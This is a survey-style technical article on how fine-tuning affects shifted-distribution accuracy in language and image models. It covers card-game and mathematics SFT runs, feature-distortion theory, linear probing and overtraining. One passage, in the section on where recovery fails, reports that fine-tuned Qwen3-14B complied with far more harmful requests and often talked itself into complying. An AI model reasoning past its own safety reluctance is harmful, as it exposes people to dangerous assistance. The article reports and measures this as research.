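A developer choosing a checkpoint from a finished run has an easier problem, because the other seeds don't matter and the only relevant shift is the one the model will face in use. Even a small labelled sample of the data from that shift can help. When Mosbach and colleagues followed a 13-billion-parameter OPT model through training, its accuracy on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on the full set. HANS is a favourable case, because its examples are so alike and the scores moved so much. With 50 examples from a more varied test set, the standard error would be about 7 points at 50% accuracy,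 which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to choose between two decent checkpoints.

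## Large generative models: an early peak, or a dip and a recovery

Two research teams have reported seemingly contradictory accuracy curves for large generative models. One team fine-tuned models on a card game and saw shifted accuracy peak early and then fall, while in-distribution (ID) accuracy kept rising. The other fine-tuned models on mathematics for eight epochs and saw accuracy in other subjects drop, recover and end above its starting level. The first result is a reason to stop early, but the second is a reason to keep training, because an early checkpoint might come from the bottom of the dip.

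Much of the conflict arises because the teams used different tests and compared the final model with different baselines. The card game's shifted test changes a rule that the model has just learned, while the mathematics team's tests do not. It is harder to explain why the teams also got opposite results when both trained models on mathematics material from the same project.

### Choosing a label and writing an answer

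In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found that fine-tuning affects models differently when they write answers than when they choose labels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a single task, then tested it on the same task with text from other sources. They compared it with the original model, which usually had a few solved examples in its prompt.

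On new sources, the fine-tuned models beat the original at recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence implies another. The best of them roughly matched it on sentiment. But they did worse than the original at writing summaries and questions, and more training examples didn't help on three of the four test sets for these tasks.

Yang and colleagues suggest that classification carries over more easily because it has only a few possible outputs, while good written answers in a new domain can look very different from those in the training set. Their scoring may also have favoured classification, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A classifier therefore couldn't lose points for answering in the wrong form, as a model that writes freely can. The study compares models only after their full two epochs of training, so it doesn't show when the harm occurred.

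### An early peak in a card game

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a generative model to reproduce given answers. The task was a game in which the player gets four cards and writes a formula that equals 24, using each card's number once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test.

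For the hand 1, 3, K, 6, a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) under the training rule and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 under the new rule. The prompt has a slot for the face-card rule, so the model presumably sees which rule applies.

The team revised the study in 2026 and added longer runs. One of them follows Qwen to checkpoint 1,600:

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
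| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 0.4 points |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 17.1 |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% | 42.8 |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 54.7 |

The gap grew by more than 54 points, with only about 7 coming from lower shifted accuracy and the rest from higher accuracy under the training rule. The fall in shifted accuracy is uncertain. On the test's 234 hands, Qwen went from 46 correct answers to 30, with 42 at checkpoint 1,300. Each score has a standard error of more than 2 points, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy.

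Another run in the revision is more convincing. Shifted accuracy fell from 16.2% at checkpoint 100 to 4.7% at checkpoint 1,200 (from 38 correct hands to 11), while ID accuracy rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. In the 2025 account, shifted accuracy also fell substantially for Llama, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and slightly for Qwen, from 19.7% to 17.1%.

The rise before the peak seems to come largely from learning the answer format. In one run, 80% of the model's outputs at checkpoint 10 had an invalid format, and shifted accuracy was zero. By checkpoint 30, less than 1% were invalid and shifted accuracy was 10%, and by checkpoint 140 it had reached 17.5%. This resembles the early rise in accuracy for image classifiers with a new final layer.

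Loss on the shifted hands started rising long before accuracy fell. It stopped improving within about 50 checkpoints, while accuracy kept improving until around checkpoint 140 in Llama. The team looked through the answers and found that the models were getting worse at reading a king as 13 but better at the arithmetic when they read it correctly. A misread card makes the rest of the correct answer very unlikely, so it raises the loss a lot. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found a similar mismatch between validation loss and task success on in-distribution tests.

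The peak also wasn't always early. The revision adds two tasks, each run with both models. In one, the models learn to give directions such as "turn north" and are tested on giving directions such as "turn left". In the other, they learn to compute the rank of a matrix and are tested on computing its determinant. In these four runs, the peak came at checkpoint 45 of 60, 95 of 100, 50 of 140 and 650 of 800. In three of them, a developer who stopped fine-tuning a fifth of the way through would have stopped well before the peak.

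Some general abilities declined too. Between the peak in shifted accuracy and the end of fine-tuning, Llama's score fell from 81% to 62% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and from 44% to 32% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen lost 6 points on CommonsenseQA and 2 on GPQA, but gained 4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. All these scores are whole percentages, so the samples were probably small, and Qwen's changes could easily be noise.

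Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning restored part of the lost accuracy, as did returning some layers' weights towards an earlier state.

### The decline on mathematics

A model that learns one rule for face cards may apply it everywhere. The revision therefore includes a broader test with data from Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1's mathematics data and tested it on other kinds of tasks. Its average score on these shifted tasks fell from a peak of 55.26 to 51.11 at the end of fine-tuning.

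The peak in this case appears to be the model before any fine-tuning, because its scores on three mathematics competitions are identical to those the revision lists elsewhere for the untrained model. For the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, the revision labels the peak as checkpoint 0. These runs show a decline from the start, without the initial rise seen in the card game.

The 7B model also gained little in mathematics. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 36.5 to 37.8, while the 3B model's fell from 26.7 to 25.7. This looks more like the early part of a run, when the model has lost its old way of answering and hasn't yet learned the new one, than like a model specializing at the expense of everything else.

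The 3B model kept getting worse at following instructions throughout fine-tuning. Its IFEval score fell from 54.2% (293 of 541 prompts) before fine-tuning to 51.8% at checkpoint 200, 44.5% at 1,400 and 39.4% (213 prompts) at 2,400. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell early and then moved up and down by a few points. These scores come from a sample of only 70 questions.

### A dip, then a recovery

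In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also took their mathematics problems from Open-R1. Their main training set has 20,480 problems with long solutions by the larger model Qwen3-32B, including its attempts, checks and changes of approach. The team kept only solutions with a correct final answer. They fine-tuned base models, which are pre-trained but not instruction-tuned.

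They first trained Qwen3-14B for one epoch, as in an earlier study that had found little transfer from mathematics to other tasks. They got a similar result, with large gains in mathematics, smaller or no gains on most other tests, and worse instruction following. Then they trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps. These results are averages over three seeds, with mathematics as the ID test. The code test is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the science test is GPQA, and the instruction-following test is IFEval.

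| Step | Epochs | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

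The gap between in-distribution and shifted scores would mean little here because the tests differ in difficulty. Ren and colleagues instead compare each score with the base model's score on the same test. By that measure, scores rose 17 points on code and nearly 22 on science.

Performance was lowest a quarter of the way through the first epoch. By the end of that epoch, it had passed the base model's on code and science. Instruction following didn't pass the base model until between the second and fourth epochs, so stopping after one epoch would have suggested that the damage was permanent.

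The recovery also appeared with other models and training data. Training on long solutions to programming problems produced a similar curve. So did training IBM's Granite-4.1-8B on the mathematics set, except that its instruction score ended at 42%, down from 55%. Scores for Google's Gemma3-27B fluctuated more but ended with large gains in mathematics and science. Ren and colleagues also cite *Through the Valley* (2025), in which a little training on long solutions made answers longer and mathematics performance worse, and more data reversed the decline. These results support the finding of a recovery, though apparently nobody outside the team has yet repeated the eight-epoch experiment with tests in other subjects.

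### Much of the dip may be unfinished answers

The length of the answers helps explain why scores fell. The model had learned to think at length before it learned to bring an answer to an end. At step 20, its average science answer was 23 times as long as the base model's. On MMLU-Pro, answers averaged more than 27,000 tokens and the team had set a limit of 32,768, so many answers must have reached the limit or come close to it.

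On GPQA, which has four options per question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 9.6% during training, then rose to 35.9% by the end. Losing scientific knowledge shouldn't bring a model much below the 25% expected from random guessing, but failing to give usable answers can. The model may have had much of the required knowledge throughout, even when its score was low.

Ren and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-14B. At step 40, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found and corrected it after a second method gave a different result.

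The paper proposes using answer length as a rough sign of how far training has progressed. Length rises sharply, then falls as the model recovers. The timing isn't exact, since code accuracy was lowest at step 20 but code answers were longest at step 40. Shorter answers also don't show that a model is accurate. But measuring length requires no labels, and an average close to the length limit is a warning that the test may be measuring whether the model finishes its answers.

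### Repetition or more steps?

Eight epochs involve both more updates and more repetition than one. To separate them, the team trained Qwen3-14B for 640 steps in three ways:

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Competition mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| About 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
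| About 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The first two runs had the same number of updates and processed the same number of examples, counting repeats. Eight passes through the small set beat one pass through the large set on all four tests, with a 13-point lead in science. The single pass did slightly better on HaluEval, a separate test of spotting made-up information. The third run did best in the table, but it processed eight times as many examples as either of the others.

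After one epoch, the model in the main experiment had trained on the same 20,000 examples in 80 large batches instead of 640 small ones, and it scored 42.0% on code and 46.1% on science. The run with eight times as many updates scored only 3.4 points higher on code and 0.7 points higher on science. The recovery therefore seems to depend more on repeated exposure to the solutions than on the number of updates, so it makes sense to measure progress in epochs, at least for long solutions.

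### Where the recovery fails

Longer training eventually caused harm, but only under some learning-rate schedules. The main experiment used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate towards zero. Qwen3-14B mostly kept its gains when this schedule was stretched to 16 epochs. With a constant rate of 0.00005, its instruction-following score fell from 67% to 61% over the last six epochs, and its other scores changed less.

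The decline was much broader with a constant rate twice as high. Code accuracy fell from 51.3% at step 320 to 30.9% at step 1,280, below the base model's 37.5%. Science accuracy fell from 58.1% to 49.7%. Accuracy in competition mathematics, the training task, also fell, from 56.7% to 37.0%. In the card game, shifted accuracy fell while ID accuracy rose.

Unfinished answers may also explain part of this late decline. Between steps 960 and 1,120, science accuracy rose from 42.3% to 57.2%, while the average answer shrank from 23,700 tokens to 10,100. This recovery was probably too fast for the decline to have been a permanent loss of knowledge.

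Small models benefited less from the same training. Qwen3-4B more than doubled its science score but gained only 4 points on code and lost slightly on instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored lower on all three tests after training than before, although its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Its science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens after eight epochs. On one number problem, it repeatedly wrote that it would check the same three candidates and never reached a conclusion.

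Safety did not recover even in the strongest model. Ren and colleagues sent Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before fine-tuning and 53.7% after eight epochs on the long solutions. When it was trained on the same problems and final answers without the reasoning, it complied with 23.3%, so the mathematics itself was probably not the main cause of the increase.

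The fine-tuned model often reasoned its way into complying, for example by concluding that its reply was for educational purposes. A word-matching detector found signs of this in 67% of replies, compared with 6% for the base model. Across checkpoints, this rate correlated with harmful compliance at 0.98. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist past obstacles and treated its own reluctance as one. This is plausible, but the detector only counts phrases, so it can't show what caused the compliance.

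### Can both results be right?

In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss the two patterns together and suggest that the teams' different test tasks explain them. This explanation fits the card game well, because the better a model learns to read a king as 10, the more likely it is to do so when the king counts as 13. Training on mathematics problems, by contrast, doesn't teach any false rule about programming or science. Shifted accuracy could therefore keep falling in the card game but recover on programming and science after training on mathematics.

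A contradictory rule can't explain all of the losses, however. Llama also lost 19 points on CommonsenseQA, where card values are irrelevant. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on Open-R1 mathematics, average accuracy on the shifted tests fell even though the data contained no such contradiction.

Training on a game can also improve performance on other tasks. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on Countdown, which, like the card game, involves combining numbers to reach a target. They used long solutions with a lot of trial and error. The model's score rose from 41.8% to 53.0% on science and from 37.5% to 43.8% on code, but fell by 3 points on instruction following. They did not test the model on Countdown with changed rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether long solutions would prevent the decline in the card game.

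Stronger models recover better, but a weak model doesn't easily explain the 7B results. In the eight-epoch experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, which matches one of the card-game models in family and size, improved from 26.9% to 35.9% on science and from 15.7% to 24.3% on code. Its instruction score fell from 41.1% to 29.3%, then recovered to 40.2%. The two teams' results are more alike at 3 billion parameters, where Ren and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B fell from 37.0% to 31.3% on instructions and from 21.0% to 10.4% on science. Model size therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, but neither team tested a model with more than 27 billion parameters.

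The length of the training answers helps explain the dip more than it does the late decline. Card-game answers are a few lines long, so training on them should not make a model start writing 20,000-token answers. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from their mathematics solutions and kept the short final explanations, the deep dip disappeared. Code accuracy never fell below 35.9% and ended at 40.3%, while instruction following rose from 64.2% to 71.7%.

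These short answers caused no late decline either, so shortness alone doesn't explain what happened in the card game. Quality may matter more. When the solutions to the same problems were short, human-written and of mixed quality, code accuracy fell from 37.5% to 6.5% and recovered only to 20.4%, and instruction following ended 11 points below the base model. The same set of questions could therefore lead to a lasting loss, a temporary dip or almost no dip, depending on who wrote the answers and how much reasoning they included.

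Jin and colleagues also used a much lower learning rate in the revised study. It started at 0.000001, one fiftieth of the rate in the main mathematics experiment, and followed a cosine schedule. If each numbered checkpoint is one step, the initial rate multiplied by the number of steps is about a thirtieth as large for Llama's card-game run as for the mathematics run. This measure is crude, but it makes it unlikely that the card-game decline came from the kind of aggressive training that damaged Qwen3-14B.

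But a low learning rate could explain the decline on Open-R1. When Ren and colleagues lowered their rate to 0.00001, Qwen3-14B scored 40.5% on instruction following in a one-epoch run and 41.6% in a two-epoch run, both far below its original 64.2%. If the other team used its usual, still lower rate on Open-R1, its models may have spent the whole run in the dip. The tiny gains in mathematics fit this explanation. The 3B model's steady decline over 2,400 checkpoints fits it less well, although a small model might not have recovered at any learning rate.

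*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for an early peak. It studies interactions, the joint effects of several parts of an input on a model's output, and finds that fine-tuning removes unhelpful ones early, for example within the first 1,000 steps. Later training mainly adds interactions that overfit the training data. But the eight-epoch run lasted only 640 steps, so its whole recovery could fall within that early phase.

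The teams also use different baselines. Jin and colleagues compare the final model with the best earlier checkpoint, so they can find a loss but never a gain. Ren and colleagues compare it with the base model. Early in the card-game run, accuracy under the new rule was zero, so even a final accuracy of 5% or 9% would be an improvement over the base model if that model also scored near zero. The decline from the peak would still matter, but it wouldn't show that fine-tuning left the model worse than it started.

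On Open-R1, the peak appears to be the starting model itself, so this explanation doesn't work. The studies may instead have used different starting models. The Qwen-2.5-7B in the revised study scored 61.4% on instruction following before fine-tuning, while Ren and colleagues measured 41.1% for their base version. The first figure comes from more lenient scoring, which may not account for the whole 20-point difference. If one team started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, that model's score had further to fall during fine-tuning.

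The choice of final checkpoint can change the result even within a single run. At checkpoints 800, 1,300 and 1,600 of the revised card-game run, Qwen's shifted accuracy was 5.6, 1.7 and 6.8 points below its peak. In the mathematics experiment, its science score was 12.6 points below the base model's after one epoch, level with it after four and 9 points above it after eight. No published run seems to continue the Open-R1 training that caused the decline until the model has clearly learned the mathematics. Such a run would show whether the lost abilities come back.

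## Why shifted accuracy can fall: theory and controlled tests of it

The card-game and mathematics runs differed in too many ways to show what makes shifted accuracy fall. The best-known theory concerns a model's features, the vectors it computes from an input before the last layer turns them into an answer. Fine-tuning changes features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs, so one last layer can't suit both. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) called this feature distortion and proved that it happens in a simplified network. The theory gives a good reason why full fine-tuning can do worse on shifted data than training the last layer alone. It explains less well why shifted accuracy can peak early and then decline, and later experiments have found causes it leaves out,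 including the learning rate and the choice of pre-training checkpoint.

### The argument in a two-layer network

The simplified network computes

f(x) = vᵀBx

where x is an input made of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v turns the features into one numerical answer. The correct answer is y = v\*ᵀB\*x for some ideal B\* and v\*. Pre-training has already produced a B close to B\*, but the head starts out random or at zero. Full fine-tuning adjusts both v and B to reduce the squared error, while linear probing freezes B and adjusts only v.

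The proof also assumes that the training inputs span only part of the input space and that the shifted inputs have components outside that part. Training steps are infinitely small, so the learning rate has no effect.

For one training example with error e = f(x) − y, the gradients are

- for the head: 2e · Bx
- for the features: 2e · vxᵀ

An untrained head gives bad answers, so e is large early on and training pushes hard on the features before the head has become any good. (If the head is exactly zero, the features get no push on the very first step, but they do as soon as the head has moved.)

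Every change to B is a multiple of xᵀ, so fine-tuning changes features only along the directions of the training inputs. If an input u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0 and its features, Bu, stay the same as after pre-training.

The link between the two gradients also keeps vvᵀ − BBᵀ constant throughout training, so the head cannot change much unless the features change too. The head is then fitted to the changed features and makes errors on inputs whose features haven't changed.

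### An example with two inputs

Suppose an input has two numbers and the model has a single feature, their sum, so B = (1, 1). The correct answer is 4 times this sum, so the pre-trained feature is perfect and the ideal head is 4. The head starts at 1. In the training data the second number is always 0, and the training example is (1, 0), with the answer 4.

Linear probing raises the head to 4, which makes the model right about every input, including (0, 1).

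Full fine-tuning starts with an answer of 1 for (1, 0), an error of −3. The gradient is −6 for the head, −6 for the first entry of B and 0 for the second. The head and the first entry therefore rise together until their product is 4:

| Stage | Head | B | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Partway | 1.5 | (1.5, 1) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| End | 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
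| Ideal | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The finished model fits its training data perfectly but outputs 2 for (0, 1) instead of 4. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the output is no closer to 4 at any earlier stage of training.

However, the answer for (0, 1) improves throughout. The gap opens because the answer for (1, 0) improves faster, so the distortion in this example limits shifted performance but never lowers it.

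The same run can produce an early peak if the pre-trained feature is imperfect. If the correct answer for (0, 1) were 1.5, the model would be exactly right partway through and then overshoot to 2, so an earlier checkpoint would be better than the final one. But linear probing would predict 4, which is worse than either checkpoint's prediction, so this early peak occurs where the theory's argument for linear probing fails.

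A better starting head reduces the distortion. The correct answer for (0, 1) is again 4 in this example. If the head starts at 3, it ends at about 3.11 and B ends at about (1.29, 1), so the model outputs 3.11 for (0, 1). If the head starts at 4, the model makes no errors and nothing changes.

### What the theorem says about every step

The main theorem gives a minimum for the shifted error of full fine-tuning:

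√(shifted error) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle between the directions that the pre-trained features use and the directions missing from the training data is θ, and the theorem requires cos θ to be positive. The ideal weights of the whole network are w\*, and ε is the error in the pre-trained features. The misalignment φ of the starting head v₀ is defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|.

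The right-hand side doesn't depend on time, so the lower bound holds at every step and no checkpoint gets below it. The head would have to get close to v\* for the model to be right about the missing directions. A head that starts far away can't do that without greatly changing the features of the training inputs, which would make the model wrong about those inputs. The model is therefore always wrong about one or the other, and the shifted data contains both.

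If the pre-trained features are poor enough, ε makes the bracketed term negative and the theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem also guarantees an error in at least one missing direction, but not necessarily in all of them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a stronger version holds but haven't proved it.

They also show that as the pre-trained features approach perfection, the shifted error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower error on in-distribution data because it can correct them.

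### Training the head first

The proposed remedy is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune the whole model from there. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features, this two-stage method has no shifted error at any step. This result is weak support for the method by itself, because linear probing alone would do equally well in that case. They couldn't derive a matching guarantee for imperfect features, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

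These are their average accuracies from 2022. All the datasets are images, and the models are a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| Method | In-distribution (6 datasets) | Shifted (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. Its lead averaged 6.9 points across all ten, mainly because it led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier models got wrong. Its lead on the other seven sets averaged about 1 point. The two-stage method was the best or roughly tied for best on all ten.

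Kumar and colleagues also tested the claim about early stopping, using oracle selection for both the checkpoint and the learning rate. This raised the average for full fine-tuning by about 2 points, to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing chosen the same way. Training the head first raised the full fine-tuning average by nearly 10 points in the same experiments.

As expected, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the theory's conditions did not hold. With weaker pre-trained features, full fine-tuning scored 71% on one shifted set and linear probing scored 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, which is very similar to the training data, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing scored 82.7%.

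The measured features fit the theory less closely. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the in-distribution features move more, but in its simplified network, features in directions missing from the training data wouldn't move at all. Real shifted images evidently share a lot with the training images. The two-stage method moved both kinds of features by only about 0.001, so its advantage may come from changing the network less overall rather than specifically from avoiding a mismatch between the two kinds of image.

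Linear probing doesn't always do better on shifted data. Full fine-tuning beat it in the 2025 image experiments by Li and colleagues, and on new topics in the language experiments by Waldis and colleagues. The theory allows for this if the pre-trained vectors weren't good enough for the task or the new topics weren't different enough from the training topics. But it gives no way to measure either condition in advance, so a developer can't use it to predict which method will do better.

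Nor can distortion explain why effective robustness faded in the networks whose features Andreassen and colleagues froze.

### The size of the head

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) tested the two-stage method on text by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets. Training the head first gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on both in-distribution and shifted data, and it changed the features less.

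Their analysis adds a second cause, the size of the head's weights. Linear probing can improve the fit only by changing the head, so the head's weights grow a lot. On RTE, their size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) rose from 0.78 to 31. After ordinary fine-tuning it was still 0.78, so nearly all the adaptation must have come from changes in the features or in the head's direction.

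With a larger head, a model can fit the labels with less distortion of its features. The larger head sends larger gradients into the features, but it also magnifies the effect of any feature change on the answer. In Tomihari and Sato's approximation, doubling the head doubles the change in the features at each step and quadruples the resulting change in the answer.

They checked this by rescaling the head before the second stage, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. At equal head sizes, the features still changed less with the two-stage method than with ordinary fine-tuning, so it also matters that the head already points in the right direction. The large head made the model overconfident, but a standard correction to its probabilities largely fixed this.

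The mathematics models training as a single small step from the starting weights, so it provides little information about late checkpoints. For the same kind of linear network, it does rederive the result that features in directions missing from the training data don't change.

### Language models with no random head

Much fine-tuning of generative models doesn't add a new head, because these models already have a language-modelling head, the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. In prompt-based fine-tuning, a developer rewrites the task as text and trains the model to produce an ordinary word such as "Yes" or "No". The language-modelling head was trained together with the features during pre-training, so the first step of the distortion argument, in which a random head sends large errors into the features, doesn't apply.

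The theory's assumption of a random head is the biggest limit on applying it to current language models. Shifted accuracy peaked and then declined in the card-game models, and dipped and then recovered in the mathematics models, but neither set of models had a random head. Some of the argument may still hold, since fine-tuning can change the features of training inputs more than those of other inputs whenever the existing head gives wrong answers. But the starting misalignment φ could be much smaller, and the error that the theory guarantees would then shrink too.

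Mosbach and colleagues compared prompt-based fine-tuning with in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights. Earlier work had found in-context learning more robust, but it had often compared a huge prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a RoBERTa model about 500 times smaller. Mosbach and colleagues used the same OPT model for both methods and gave each 16 examples from RTE or MNLI.

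The table gives the average HANS accuracy of fine-tuning minus that of in-context learning, in percentage points. The fine-tuned checkpoint was chosen by its in-distribution accuracy under "ID choice" and by its HANS accuracy under "oracle".

| OPT model | RTE, ID choice | RTE, oracle | MNLI, ID choice | MNLI, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
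| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

At equal size, fine-tuning did about as well as in-context learning or clearly better. Repeating the comparison on RTE with Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters gave differences of 0 to +8 points when the checkpoint was chosen on in-distribution data. The oracle columns are biased toward fine-tuning, because in-context learning had no comparable help from HANS labels. They also show that the tie at 30 billion parameters depends on which checkpoint a researcher keeps.

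In-context learning is a weak baseline here. With MNLI examples in its prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 56.7% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The smallest models did poorly with both methods, so the ties between the two methods at those sizes mean little.

Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT on RTE with a randomly initialized head. Prompt-based fine-tuning did better overall, as the distortion account predicts. But it also did better on RTE itself, and 16 examples are very few for learning a new head, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distortion.

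Keeping the pre-trained head doesn't guarantee robustness either. Mosbach and colleagues cite a study in which prompt-based fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large produced models that relied on word-overlap shortcuts, and relied on them more when trained on more data. In some of their own runs, HANS accuracy swung widely and changed dramatically after about 75 steps. A randomly initialized head can't explain either result, because these models kept the pre-trained one.

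### Limiting the drift directly

Fine-tuning can do damage even without a new head, and one way to limit the damage is to control how fast the model's answers change. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, first fine-tune a copy of the model in the usual way. They then train the original model towards a mixture of its own output probabilities and the copy's. After each round they recompute the mixture from the updated model, so the target moves gradually towards the copy.

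The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic school mathematics or on medical calculations lowered performance on earlier abilities, such as general knowledge and programming, by more than 53%. The gradual method reduced this drop to under 5% and kept most of the gain on the new task.

If every round matched its target perfectly, the gradual method would eventually reach the same output probabilities as the fine-tuned copy. The difference in forgetting therefore suggests that how the model reaches those probabilities matters, not only the probabilities themselves. In practice the method stops after a limited number of rounds, so the model may also have changed less overall. Either way, the result supports the broad idea that large changes damage what the model learned in pre-training, but it doesn't test the mechanism in Kumar and colleagues' proof.

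### Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

In the distortion theory, better pre-trained features improve linear probing and increase its advantage over full fine-tuning. The theory doesn't imply that a better-trained starting model will be worse after fine-tuning than a less-trained one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases of this and named the effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

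One study took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. It tuned the learning rate separately for every checkpoint and averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, that last checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the shifted tests overall, it was no better than a model pre-trained on half as much text.

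These losses are small, and Springer and colleagues found none in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, also pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with more pre-training, but its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell.

The OLMo checkpoints also differ in learning rate, not just in the amount of text, because the learning rate fell throughout pre-training. To remove this difference, the team pre-trained its own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and ended every run at a learning rate of zero.

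They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how well the models still predicted web text. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more the same noise worsened its predictions. As pre-training continued, the noised model's predictions first improved, because the underlying model was improving, and then got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and a larger rate made the decline start earlier in pre-training.

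A linear model in the paper shows how this can happen. Pre-training learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but noise in the weights then adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the added error is 0.2σ. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.25 and adds 0.10, a net reduction of 0.15. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01 and adds 0.02, so the error would be lower if pre-training stopped before learning that feature.

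Random noise hurt the models even though it involves no training examples and favours no direction. Part of the damage from fine-tuning may therefore come from disturbing sensitive weights, whether or not the change suits some kinds of input better than others. This fits the general claim that changing a pre-trained model can harm it, but it doesn't explain why some models are more sensitive than others. Springer and colleagues mention training the head first as a possible remedy but don't test it.

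Tuning the learning rate helped only sometimes. Even with the rate that worked best on the new task, extra pre-training eventually made models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification tasks. A smaller rate could delay the decline but gave a worse result on the new task.

### The learning rate during fine-tuning

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on the same kind of instruction data, at a range of constant learning rates. They compared runs at equal training loss, so that a low rate wouldn't seem less damaging just because the model had learned less.

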